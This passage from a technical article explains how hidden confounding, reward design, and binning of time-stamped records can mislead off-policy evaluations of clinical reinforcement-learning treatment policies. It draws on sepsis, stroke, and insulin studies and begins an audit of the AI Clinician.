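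If the record included frailty, treated robust patients would get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and treated frail patients a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the estimate would be the correct 30%. The effective sample size would fall to 320, so by that measure the correct estimate would look worse than the wrong one.

Adjusting for an imperfect record of frailty may not correct the ranking. Suppose a nurse's checklist classifies 80% of the patients in each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to treatment. After adjusting for the checklist, researchers would estimate mortality at about 23% if everyone is treated and 32% if nobody is. The gap narrows from 13 points to about 8, but the harmful policy still ranks first.

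### The same error can condemn a good policy

Now suppose the treatment lowers mortality by 5 percentage points in each group, to 5% in robust patients and 35% in frail ones. Clinicians give it more often to patients who seem to need it more, so 20% of robust patients and 80% of frail ones receive it.

| Treatment | Who mostly receives it | Estimated mortality, all treated | True mortality, all treated | Mortality under current care |
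| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Robust patients | 21% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Beneficial | Frail patients | 29% | 20% | 22.5% |

In the second case, the always-treat policy would save 25 lives per 1,000 patients, but the evaluation predicts 65 extra deaths. A low estimated value is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the evaluator knows why clinicians treated some patients and not others.

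Both patterns are plausible in sepsis. Clinicians usually treat the sickest patients more aggressively, as in the second case. But *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) describes how the first could arise if undiagnosed heart failure delays the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics. Patients with a worse outlook would then get antibiotics later, and early antibiotics would look more effective than they are.

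### A simulator with two hidden variables

Researchers can show this kind of failure directly with simulated patients. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) built a sepsis simulator in which each patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. A patient dies if at least three of these four vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and every treatment has stopped. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

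The simulated clinicians knew everything about each patient, including whether the patient had diabetes, and followed the best possible policy except 5% of the time, when they departed from it at random. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 stays, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a new policy from what remained. They then evaluated the new policy in three ways. Its estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' policy under both weighted importance sampling and a transition model.

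The third method was *counterfactual* evaluation, which replays each recorded stay with different treatments but the same luck, so a patient who recovered against the odds is equally lucky in the replay. The method needs an extra assumption, one that no data can test, about how chance operates. It gave a similarly optimistic result because it used the same transition model. When Oberst and Sontag ran the new policy on 1,000 fresh simulated patients, it did worse than the clinicians.

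The replays also showed how the policy caused harm. In about 10% of the recorded stays, the patient had died, but the model predicted that they would most likely have gone home under the new policy. In one of these stays, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose variable. Most patients whose other three vital signs were normal went home soon after treatment stopped, so the model predicted a quick discharge for this patient too. A doctor who read the full chart would have noticed the glucose readings. Reviewing charts can therefore uncover recorded variables that researchers left out of the analysis, but it can't uncover observations that clinicians never wrote down.

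The policy used only treatments that appeared in the records for the same state, so a complete lack of support does not explain the failure. The small sample may explain part of it, and Oberst and Sontag attribute the policy's poor performance to both the limited sample and the missing variables. They also designed the experiment to produce a bad policy, so it shows that three estimates can agree and all be wrong about a harmful policy, but not how often this happens.

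### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

No calculation can recover the effect of a factor that nobody recorded. In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers instead assume a limit on its influence and calculate the range of values that a policy could then have.

One common limit concerns the odds of treatment. If clinicians treat 80% of a group, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability of treatment *a* in the recorded state *s*, and $\mu(a \mid s,u)$ the probability once the hidden factor *u* is known. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a limit equivalent to

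$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a \mid s,u)\big)}{\mu(a \mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a \mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on treatment, and if Γ is 2, it can at most double or halve the odds of treatment.

In the first frailty example, half the patients received the treatment, and 21% of that half died. Researchers don't know how many of the other half would have died if clinicians had treated them. By Bayes' rule, the limit on the odds means that their mortality under treatment would be between 21% divided by Γ and 21% times Γ. With Γ = 2, that range is 10.5% to 42%. Averaging the two halves gives a mortality of 15.8% to 31.5% for the always-treat policy.

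| Γ | Chance of treatment can range over | Possible mortality if everyone is treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% only | 21% |
| 1.25 | 44% to 56% | 18.9% to 23.6% |
| 1.62 | 38% to 62% | 17.0% to 27.5% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 15.8% to 31.5% |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 13.1% to 50.6% |

(The same limit applies to the proportion who survive, which slightly lowers the top of the last range.)

At Γ = 1.62, the upper end of the policy's estimated mortality range reaches 27.5%, the mortality under current care. A hidden factor that moved the chance of treatment between 38% and 62% could therefore account for the policy's entire apparent benefit. A clinician could easily name such a factor, so a careful evaluator would not rely on the estimate. In this example, frailty affects treatment much more strongly, corresponding to Γ = 4.

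But the analysis does not detect the harm either. To show that the policy is harmful, the lowest mortality in the range would have to be above 27.5%, and it never is. With the correct Γ of 4, the range runs from 13% to 51%, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from it. A larger sample would not narrow the range, because it is already calculated as if the data were unlimited.

Sensitivity analysis also helps evaluators avoid rejecting good policies. In the second frailty example, the beneficial policy appears to raise mortality from 22.5% to 29%. That apparent harm could vanish at a Γ of about 1.8, so the evaluator would have good reason not to reject the policy.

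The data can't determine Γ, so someone has to choose it. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions. Published values of Γ aren't always directly comparable because definitions differ. Hess and colleagues compare the odds for a patient with a known hidden factor to the odds for everyone in the same recorded state. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with different hidden factors, and by their definition frailty has a Γ of 4 / 0.25 = 16. Two studies that are both robust "up to Γ = 4" may therefore differ greatly in robustness if they use different definitions.

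### Tighter ranges for a single decision

A crude method can produce a much wider range than the data require. The simplest bound for a single confounded decision divides every good outcome's contribution by Γ and multiplies every bad outcome's contribution by Γ. Both cannot fully happen at once, because the proportions of patients must still add up to 100%. Namkoong and colleagues derived a tighter bound that accounts for this.

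The test used Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with stays of up to five steps, and compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. The simulated clinicians gave antibiotics more often to patients who were going to do well anyway, and the records contained no sign of this. With Γ set to 2, which means treating 59% of those patients and 41% of the others, ordinary evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. Antibiotics did help, however, and the tighter bound confirmed this while the crude bound could not. In a second test, with a true Γ of 5, the tighter bound favoured antibiotics up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, while the crude bound did so only up to 1.75.

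Another simulation, based on a trial in children with autism who speak very little, is closer to the problem of detecting harm. One policy gave every child a speech-generating device from the start. The other began with language therapy and added the device after 12 weeks for children who were responding slowly. Namkoong and colleagues first made the second policy worse and let the simulated clinicians choose treatments partly using hidden information about which children would benefit from the device. Ordinary evaluation ranked the worse policy first. With an assumed Γ of 2, the bound showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. When they changed the simulation so that the second policy was better, the bound supported it up to a Γ of 4.2.

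Hess and colleagues study a single decision among several treatments. Their bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range is consistent with both the data and the chosen Γ, and their estimator has the lowest variance that theory allows. The ranges in the frailty table are also sharp. Sharpness matters because an unnecessarily wide range makes an evaluator reject policies that the data could have supported. But better statistics can't remove the uncertainty from the hidden factor.

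### Confounding at every step

A hospital stay involves many decisions, and a lasting trait such as frailty can influence all of them. Namkoong and colleagues use a deliberately simple case to show how badly this can distort an evaluation. A hidden coin toss decides whether each patient does well, and treatment makes no difference at all. At every step, clinicians are somewhat more likely to treat the patients who are going to do well. Among patients who receive treatment at all *T* steps, the ratio of good to bad outcomes is

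$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{always treated})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{always treated})} = \Gamma^{T/2}$$

Suppose a good outcome means survival and Γ is 2 by their definition, so clinicians treat 59% of the patients who will survive and 41% of those who will die. The true survival rate is 50% under every policy, but an evaluation with unlimited data would give these figures.

| Steps | Estimated survival, always treat | Estimated survival, never treat |
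| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 1% |

If clinicians are slightly more likely at each of 13 steps to give a useless treatment to patients who are doing better in ways the record does not show, the treatment will look almost perfect. A treatment that killed a modest number of patients would look nearly as good.

For this reason, Namkoong and colleagues limit their tighter bound to cases where hidden information affects only one decision, at a known time. They argue that this is realistic for the first dose of antibiotics in sepsis, because the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The argument is less convincing for fluids and vasopressors, because clinicians can react to mottled skin or an ashen appearance at any point in the stay. Extending the method to even a few confounded decisions creates an optimisation problem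 that the existing technique can't solve. Namkoong and colleagues also found too few matching patients for reliable estimates beyond about ten steps.

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allow hidden factors at every step. They set the limit on patients' progress instead of on treatment odds. The true probability of each next state can differ from the one in the records by a factor of at most Λ in either direction. To find the worst case, they replace the ordinary average over next states in FQE with

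$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\,\text{(average of } v \text{ over the worst } \tfrac{1}{\Lambda+1} \text{ of next states)}$$

where *v* is the predicted value of the next state. With Λ = 2, half of the prediction comes from the ordinary average and half from the worst third of next states. If two thirds of patients move to a state worth 0.9 and one third to a state worth 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.7 and the worst case is 0.5.

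The method gives sharp bounds that remain valid in some cases where part of the fitted model is wrong, although they may then be wider. In a small synthetic problem with 20,000 recorded transitions, it estimated the worst-case value more accurately than two simpler methods.

Even sharp bounds widen quickly over a long stay. In the earlier example of a 2% risk of death at each of 13 steps, Λ = 2 allows a risk of 1% to 4% per step, so mortality could range from 12% to 41%.

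The method also assumes that the hidden factors at each step are independent of those at earlier steps. This might hold for a momentary distraction on the ward, but not for frailty, which persists from one day to the next. Bennett and colleagues point out that a hidden factor that carries over between steps can change values by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method therefore does not cover the chronic conditions that clinicians are most likely to notice and take into account.

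### Baseline prognosis in a stroke registry

Confounding can also come from factors that researchers recorded but did not fully adjust for. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines this problem in 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain) at 20 large hospitals in South Korea. The policy chose among six combinations of anti-clotting and cholesterol-lowering drugs, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on the patient's disability score after three months, which ranges from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and was divided by 6 and made negative. It also included a penalty for early deterioration (a clear worsening of symptoms within 72 hours).

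FQE estimated the policy's value to be 0.0101 higher than the physicians' (p = 0.0002). One point of disability corresponds to 0.167 on this scale, so the apparent gain was about 0.06 of a point. That is too small to matter to a patient, but it was statistically strong enough to support a claim that the policy outperformed physicians.

The paper then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A model predicted each patient's disability from 743 characteristics available before treatment, and the new reward included only the difference between actual and predicted outcomes. The same procedure could also be applied to early deterioration.

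| Reward | Policy minus physicians (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Disability and early deterioration as recorded | +0.0101 (0.0058 to 0.0145) |
| Prognosis removed from disability only | −0.0065 (−0.0111 to −0.0019) |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 (−0.0024 to 0.0075) |

With prognosis removed from both parts, the gain is no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). In the middle row, the policy looks significantly worse than the physicians. In a similar analysis of disability after one year in 35,744 patients, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

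The paper calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. According to the paper, it arises because disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and the evaluation wrongly counts part of this relationship as an effect of treatment.

The predicted outcome depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting it changes every policy's value by the same amount. In a perfect evaluation, the difference between a given policy and the physicians would therefore stay the same. A large change in that difference suggests that the estimator had not properly adjusted for severity, which is another reason to suspect that the original estimate was wrong.

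However, the comparison does not prove this. The learning program also trained on the reward, so the rows may be for different policies. The adjusted reward also dropped the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for near-complete recovery. Either difference could explain some of the change.

Removing prognosis could also remove part of a real benefit. If certain patients nearly always receive a drug, a model predicting their outcomes from baseline data will include some of the drug's effect. The paper estimates that this could hide up to 27% of a true effect. In a version of the analysis without the deterioration penalty, correcting for this would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still tiny.

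The findings come from one registry and a two-step problem in which 98% of the recorded features stayed the same from one step to the next. They may not apply to intensive care, where patients change by the hour. The analysis excluded about 4,900 patients who had no three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average. The paper's only author works for a medical AI company, although the result does little to promote medical AI products.

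This adjustment can correct only for recorded severity. In the frailty example, all 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, so the model would predict the same outcome for each. Subtracting that prediction would leave the misleading gap between 21% and 34% unchanged.

### Passing an E-value check

The stroke paper also calculated an *E-value*, a widely used summary of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. It is the smallest risk ratio that the confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. For an observed risk ratio *RR* above 1,

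$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

In the first frailty example, untreated patients die 34/21 = 1.62 times as often as treated ones, which gives an E-value of about 2.6. Frailty is four times as common among the untreated, and frail patients die three to four times as often as robust ones. Both ratios are above 2.6, so frailty is strong enough to explain the apparent benefit.

The stroke policy's gain of 0.0101 disappeared after the adjustment for prognosis, even though its E-value was 18.37, which would normally mean that only an implausibly strong confounder could explain the gain. According to the paper, a high E-value is not enough, because the calculation covers hidden factors but not severity that enters through the reward.

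A simpler problem with this E-value is the way the gain was converted to a risk ratio. The conversion was needed because the stroke policy's gain is a difference in average reward. The paper divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential. A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough patients any gain, however small, would get an enormous E-value. The paper describes the conversion as non-standard and reports that the result ranges from 18 to 302 depending on how the standard error is calculated.

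A more common conversion divides the gain by the standard deviation of outcomes between patients, which does not shrink in larger samples. The gain is about 0.06 points of disability and the standard deviation is 1.7 points, so the risk ratio is roughly 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2. By that calculation, even a weak hidden confounder could have produced the gain. The policy passed the check because its estimate was precise, which does not protect against confounding.

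### Looking for an accidental experiment

Some methods don't require every confounder to be recorded. They use something that affects which treatment patients receive but has no other connection with their outcomes, so that it works almost like random assignment. The stroke paper tried this with 6,458 patients who had an irregular heartbeat, using the fact that some hospitals prescribed anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots) more often than others.

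Ten of 28 patient characteristics also differed significantly between hospitals with high and low prescribing rates, so differences in outcome could not be attributed to the drugs, and the estimate was too imprecise to be useful. A second attempt compared hospitals before and after they adopted a new drug combination, but outcomes at those hospitals had already been following different trends. The researcher could see why both attempts failed, but an evaluation that assumes there are no hidden confounders does not reveal such problems.

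### Checking whether the treatment groups match

Researchers in other areas of medicine often check *covariate balance*. They weight each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment that patient received, then compare the treatment groups. If the probabilities are right, the groups should have similar recorded characteristics after weighting. They commonly accept a standardised difference below 0.25.

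*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2022) applied this check to the usual sepsis problem, with stays of up to 18 steps. The groups did not meet the 0.25 threshold. On held-out patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps and generally made them less alike after that. With only the five fluid-dose options, weighting helped for the first four steps.

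The number of possible treatment sequences explains much of this. With 25 dose combinations, there are 625 sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, so each sequence soon has very few patients. The weights also become extremely large.

Spear and colleagues tried two standard remedies for large weights, capping them and dividing them by their total. Both seemed to improve balance in later steps, but the improvement was misleading. Once every weight reaches the cap, all patients count equally, as they would with no weighting. Dividing by the total has a similar effect when a treatment sequence has only one patient, because that patient's weight cancels out. A study that uses such weights and reports good balance late in the stay may therefore not have adjusted for confounding at all.

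Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the existing balance measures are inadequate for such long sequences of decisions. They can't tell from their results which is true. Their measure divides by a smaller quantity than the usual measure does, which makes differences look larger, so the 0.25 threshold may be too strict for it. The finding that weighting stops helping after a few steps does not depend on that threshold.

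They also suggest, but did not investigate, that the balance check could become a test for hidden confounding if the model of treatment were flexible enough. The frailty example gives reason to doubt this. Its treated and untreated patients have identical records, so every recorded characteristic balances perfectly, even though the treatment kills 5 in every 100 patients who receive it.

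## Errors in data preparation that held-out records share

Researchers preparing the data can discard or misplace information that clinicians recorded, which can distort an evaluation in the same way as unrecorded frailty.

A held-out test set can expose a policy that has overfitted its training sample, but it can't expose errors in data preparation that affect all the records. Researchers run the same code on training and test patients. If that code places a drug before the event that prompted it, the error appears in both groups and recurs as consistently as a real physiological effect would. Records from a second hospital won't expose the error either if they pass through the same code.

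Data preparation errors that held-out records share usually come from *binning*, which replaces irregularly timed events with one summary per fixed time step. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from health records. Researchers resampled the data into regular time steps in 43 of the studies and relied on retrospective evaluation alone in 45.

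### A fall in blood pressure inside one window

In this invented example, a patient's mean arterial pressure averages 76 mmHg between 04:00 and 08:00. Clinicians usually aim for at least 65. In the next four hours the pressure falls, a nurse starts a vasopressor at 09:30, and the pressure recovers.

| Time | 08:15 | 08:45 | 09:15 | 09:45 | 10:15 | 10:45 | 11:15 | 11:45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
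| Pressure (mmHg) | 74 | 66 | 54 | 58 | 68 | 74 | 78 | 80 |

The average of these eight readings is 69. If researchers take both the state and the treatment from this window, the patient appears to have received a vasopressor while their pressure was normal. Five of the readings came after the drug was started, so the state already includes part of the drug's effect. This error is called *look-ahead bias* because the state uses readings that nobody at the bedside could have known at 09:30.

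Tang, Yao and colleagues examine this misalignment in sepsis research in *Off by a beat* (2026). The recommended correction, which Sun and Tang also use, is to take the state from one window and the treatment from the next. This keeps the drug's effects out of the state but creates a different problem in this example.

| How researchers build the record | Pressure before treatment | Treatment | Pressure afterwards |
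| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event by event | 54 | Vasopressor | Rises to 80 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 69 | Vasopressor | 80 (average of the next window) |
| State from the preceding window | 76 | Vasopressor | 69 |

In the last row, a patient with healthy blood pressure receives a vasopressor, and the pressure then drops. The drop was the reason for giving the drug, but in this row it looks like the drug's effect.

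### How look-ahead bias can hide extra deaths

Look-ahead bias can reverse the estimated effect of a treatment on survival even when clinicians assign the treatment at random. Suppose 1,000 patients all have a blood pressure of 54, and clinicians toss a coin to decide who gets a vasopressor. The drug lowers mortality from 26% to 20%. Researchers then sort the patients by average blood pressure over the whole time window, most of which comes after the coin toss.

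| Average pressure in the window | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 400 | 40 (10%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Low | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Within each row, the treated patients die more often. Those whose pressure stayed low despite the drug were the sickest, and many of those who recovered with the drug would not have recovered without it. An evaluation that treats average pressure as the state estimates mortality under a never-treat policy as 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. Mortality under current care is 23%, so withholding the drug seems to prevent 40 deaths per 1,000 patients, when it would actually cause 30 additional deaths.

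Importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) both give an estimate of 19%. The average importance weight is exactly 1 and the effective sample size is about 430, so the sample checks look fine.

Taking the state from before the coin toss would correct the estimate here. On a real ward, though, clinicians give the drug in response to the fall in pressure. If both happen in the same window, the state from the preceding window omits the reason for treatment. Patients who are about to collapse then look identical to patients who stay well, and because mostly the first group gets the drug, the drug looks harmful again.

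### How often cause and effect change places

Frost and colleagues measured this reversal in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions. They found 39,342 high glucose readings followed by an increase in the insulin rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. In over 70% of these pairs, the reading and the insulin change fell in the same time step. Because the researchers had taken the state from the preceding window, as recommended, the prepared data placed the insulin change before the reading in each of those cases.

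The share is so high because the delay between reading and response is short compared with the time step. If a reading falls at a random point in a step and the response comes 14 minutes later, both fall in the same step about 77% of the time with one-hour steps and about 94% with four-hour steps. Some of the counted responses may have had other causes, since the researchers inferred them from timing and glucose thresholds. They did not measure vasopressors, but any treatment that staff adjust within minutes should have the same problem.

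Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously low or high glucose. Readings of 3.0, 8.0, 8.5 and 8.5 mmol/L average 7.0, which is normal, although the first is low enough to need prompt treatment. If researchers calculate the reward from such averages, it does not penalize a policy for causing brief episodes of low glucose.

### Binning as a source of confounding

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, describe the problem as a form of confounding. Clinicians choose treatments based on patients' particular measurements at particular times. When researchers average those measurements, they hide a confounder that the original records contained.

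Schulam and Saria simulated a series of measurements in which treatment was more likely after low readings. They gave each model the correct value of everything except the treatment's effect, which the model had to estimate. When they averaged the measurements over 20 or 25 of the simulation's time steps but kept the exact time of every treatment, the model got the wrong sign for one of the two numbers describing that effect. The bias vanished when treatment did not depend on earlier readings, as expected if confounding caused it. A model that used the original measurement times recovered the correct effect.

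Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove exactly when such a loss matters for a single decision. Suppose several detailed histories *h* end up as the same processed record. The data can identify a policy's value only if, for each treatment *a* that the policy uses, the weight

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}$$

is the same for all of those histories. A policy that works from the processed record necessarily treats them alike, but this is not enough, because the clinicians may not have done so.

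For example, two equally large groups of patients could both have an average blood pressure of 69 before the treatment decision. In one group, pressure is steady, and clinicians give 10% of patients a vasopressor. In the other, pressure has dropped from 84 to 54, and clinicians give the drug to 90%. An evaluation of a policy of treating everyone should give each treated patient a weight of 10 in the steady group and about 1.1 in the falling group. If the prepared data contain only the average pressure, the groups look identical, with a combined treatment rate of 50%. Every treated patient then gets a weight of 2, and the falling group supplies 90% of the estimate's total weight instead of half.

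Shorter time steps help, but they may be less useful than keeping the right measurement. Lee and colleagues used step counts from HeartSteps, a study of an app that encourages physical activity, and checked whether binned counts still showed if a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. The answer was unclear at 6.4% to 6.9% of 6,590 time points with 5-minute bins, and at 33% to 51% with 30-minute bins, depending on where the bins began. Adding back the 40-minute total settled every case. For a vasopressor, the equivalent might be the last blood pressure reading before each dose change.

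### A trial on simulated patients

To find out whether an evaluation would notice the damage, Frost and colleagues needed patients on whom they could safely try the finished policies. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from the UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. Insulin decisions came at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours. A reasonably competent program played the clinician and produced 10 million recorded time steps, which the researchers prepared in three ways:

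- The unprocessed version kept each decision and its true duration.
- The interpolated version recorded a new decision every 10 minutes, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions.
- The binned version averaged observations and doses over two or four hours, with the state taken from the preceding window.

They trained policies on each version with two standard learning methods, as well as a policy that only imitated the simulated clinician. Then they ran all of the policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

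Both learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on unprocessed data. When the data were grouped into four-hour bins, every policy did worse than the clinician, and performance was up to 60% below that of policies trained on unprocessed data. Under imitation policies trained on binned data, nearly every simulated stay ended early because glucose reached an extreme level, below 0.6 mmol/L or above 33.3 mmol/L.

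FQE predicted 1.5- to 3-fold improvements for policies trained on binned data, but these policies matched or fell below their baseline. The predictions used starting states from the six unseen patients, whose records the researchers had binned in the same way. The FQE models had learned from the same patients as the policies, which can inflate an estimate by itself. But that was also true of the unprocessed and interpolated data, where the predictions for both learning methods were fairly accurate, so binning is the more likely cause. The policies had learned doses that worked well in the binned records, and FQE estimated their value from those same records.

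Interpolation caused a different failure. Most policies trained on interpolated data did not improve on the clinician, because they were trained as if the dose could be corrected every 10 minutes. A dose that is safe for 10 minutes can be dangerous if nobody revisits it for two hours. However, FQE did not overrate these policies, so an evaluator could have rejected them.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to hospital records. The simulated patients had only a few recorded variables, so averaging may have destroyed more of the useful information than it would in intensive care. The gaps between decisions were also random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), notes two further limits. The insulin doses were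 continuous, unlike the 25 dose combinations common in sepsis research, and FQE was the only evaluation method. Nobody has shown in this simulator whether importance sampling would have done better, though it would have had to use the same altered records.

### Keeping the true intervals

The remedy that Frost and colleagues propose is to keep each decision at its real time and build the waiting time into the calculation. In FQE, the target for decision *k* becomes

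$$r_k + \gamma^{\Delta t_k}\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s_{k+1})\,Q(s_{k+1},a')$$

where $\Delta t_k$ is the time until the next decision and $r_k$ is the discounted reward collected while waiting. With a discount of 0.999 per minute, a result one hour away counts for 94% of its value and a result four hours away for 79%. The standard formula applies the same discount to both if each is one decision away.

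Researchers have to define what counts as a decision. A nurse who checks a patient's glucose and leaves the insulin pump alone has made a decision, but the record contains no entry for it. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) therefore count every glucose measurement as a decision point. They look for a change in the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the measurement until 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next one. If the rate changes by less than 0.25 units per hour, they record a decision to maintain it. This produced 376,310 decisions for 12,209 MIMIC-IV patients.

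Even this careful dataset has gaps that matter for detecting harm. Frost and Harris removed decisions that changed the rate by more than 5.5 units per hour, to keep learned policies within a safer range, so an evaluation with these data can't show what happens after a very large dose change. They also excluded the most extreme laboratory results as outliers, and they acknowledge that true timing can't make up for bedside observations that nobody recorded.

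### Do shorter steps give a different answer?

Critics of the AI Clinician have objected to its four-hour steps. Sun and Tang tested this choice on 18,377 intensive care stays by learning policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They also prepared the test records at all four step sizes and selected a policy for each combination. The table gives their weighted importance sampling results for policies that used the nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' behaviour. On this scale, the clinicians' value is 94.09.

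| Step size in learning | Value on one-hour test data (95% interval) | ESS | Value on four-hour test data (95% interval) | ESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90) | 48 | 94.87 (92.66 to 96.90) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12 to 97.98) | 47 | 94.87 (92.65 to 96.80) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03 to 99.39) | 26 | 94.92 (92.53 to 96.73) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60 to 96.42) | 50 | 94.37 (92.02 to 96.30) | 144 |

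Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable policies overall, but the evidence is thin because the intervals within each column overlap heavily. On four-hour data the first three rows are practically identical, partly because the researchers evaluated a cruder policy than the one they had trained. Records in four-hour steps don't show what a one-hour policy would have done in the second, third and fourth hours, so the researchers assumed that it repeated its first choice.

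Shortening the steps from four hours to one gives a policy four times as many chances to differ from the clinicians' decisions, and the effective sample size falls from around 160 to 50 or fewer. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a record that distorts the timing and one with too few patients whose treatment matches the policy.

Sun and Tang estimated all the values in the table from binned records, so the similarity of those values is not evidence that binning is harmless. Frost and colleagues found that such estimates can be far too high. Only a comparison with the original event times, or with patients treated under the policy, could show whether binning is harmless.

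### A new random start, a different policy

Grouping patients into states raises a similar problem. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies agreed on only 26% of treatments after a new random start, and that agreement fell to 14% when they used 200 clusters instead of 100. Choosing evenly at random among 25 treatments would give 4% agreement.

A held-out test would not reveal this instability, because researchers assign the test patients to the clusters they have already chosen and so evaluate each version of the policy using its own definition of a state. The disagreement may be harmless where several doses work equally well. But if two policies are rated highly and recommend different doses for most patients, an auditor should ask for evidence that the choice of dose makes little difference in the states where they disagree.

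### What to ask for

Summary statistics of the processed data will not expose these errors, so an auditor needs some of the raw, time-stamped records. Useful requests include:

- The original events for a sample of stays, printed beside the processed rows. The sample should include patients who died and patients for whom the policy departs furthest from the clinicians. For each change of dose, the auditor can compare the last reading before it with the state in the processed row.
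- The exact start and end of the window behind each state, treatment, reward and next state, and whether the value is an average, a minimum or the last reading.
- The share of dose changes that fall in the same window as the reading that seems to have prompted them, and the share of windows with more than one dose change.
- The number of episodes of low blood pressure or low glucose in the raw records, and how many remain after averaging.
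- A count of everything removed, with the outcomes of the patients concerned. Sun and Tang, for example, kept only stays long enough for an eight-hour step, which could exclude patients who died quickly.
- The source of each treatment time, since an order may precede the actual dose by an hour or more.
- A repeat of the whole analysis with the windows starting an hour later and with a new random start for the clustering. The original policy should also be evaluated on the newly prepared records, because a policy whose advantage depends on where a window begins has not been shown to help anyone.

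## Auditing the AI Clinician: the sepsis policy, its critics and the authors' reply

The AI Clinician is the best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) estimated in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its treatment choices were reliably better than those of human clinicians. Within four months, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) disputed this in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The developers replied point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

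### How the researchers built the policy

Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They trained policies on 80% of the admissions and used the other 20% to choose among them. They then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units, from a database run by Philips.

Each patient's record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states, and the possible treatments were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The Philips database had no 90-day outcomes, so the final test used in-hospital deaths.

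To learn the policy, the researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then applied *policy iteration*. This method starts with a random policy $\pi_0$, calculates the value of every state under it, and switches each state to the treatment with the best predicted result:

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi_k}(s')\big]$$

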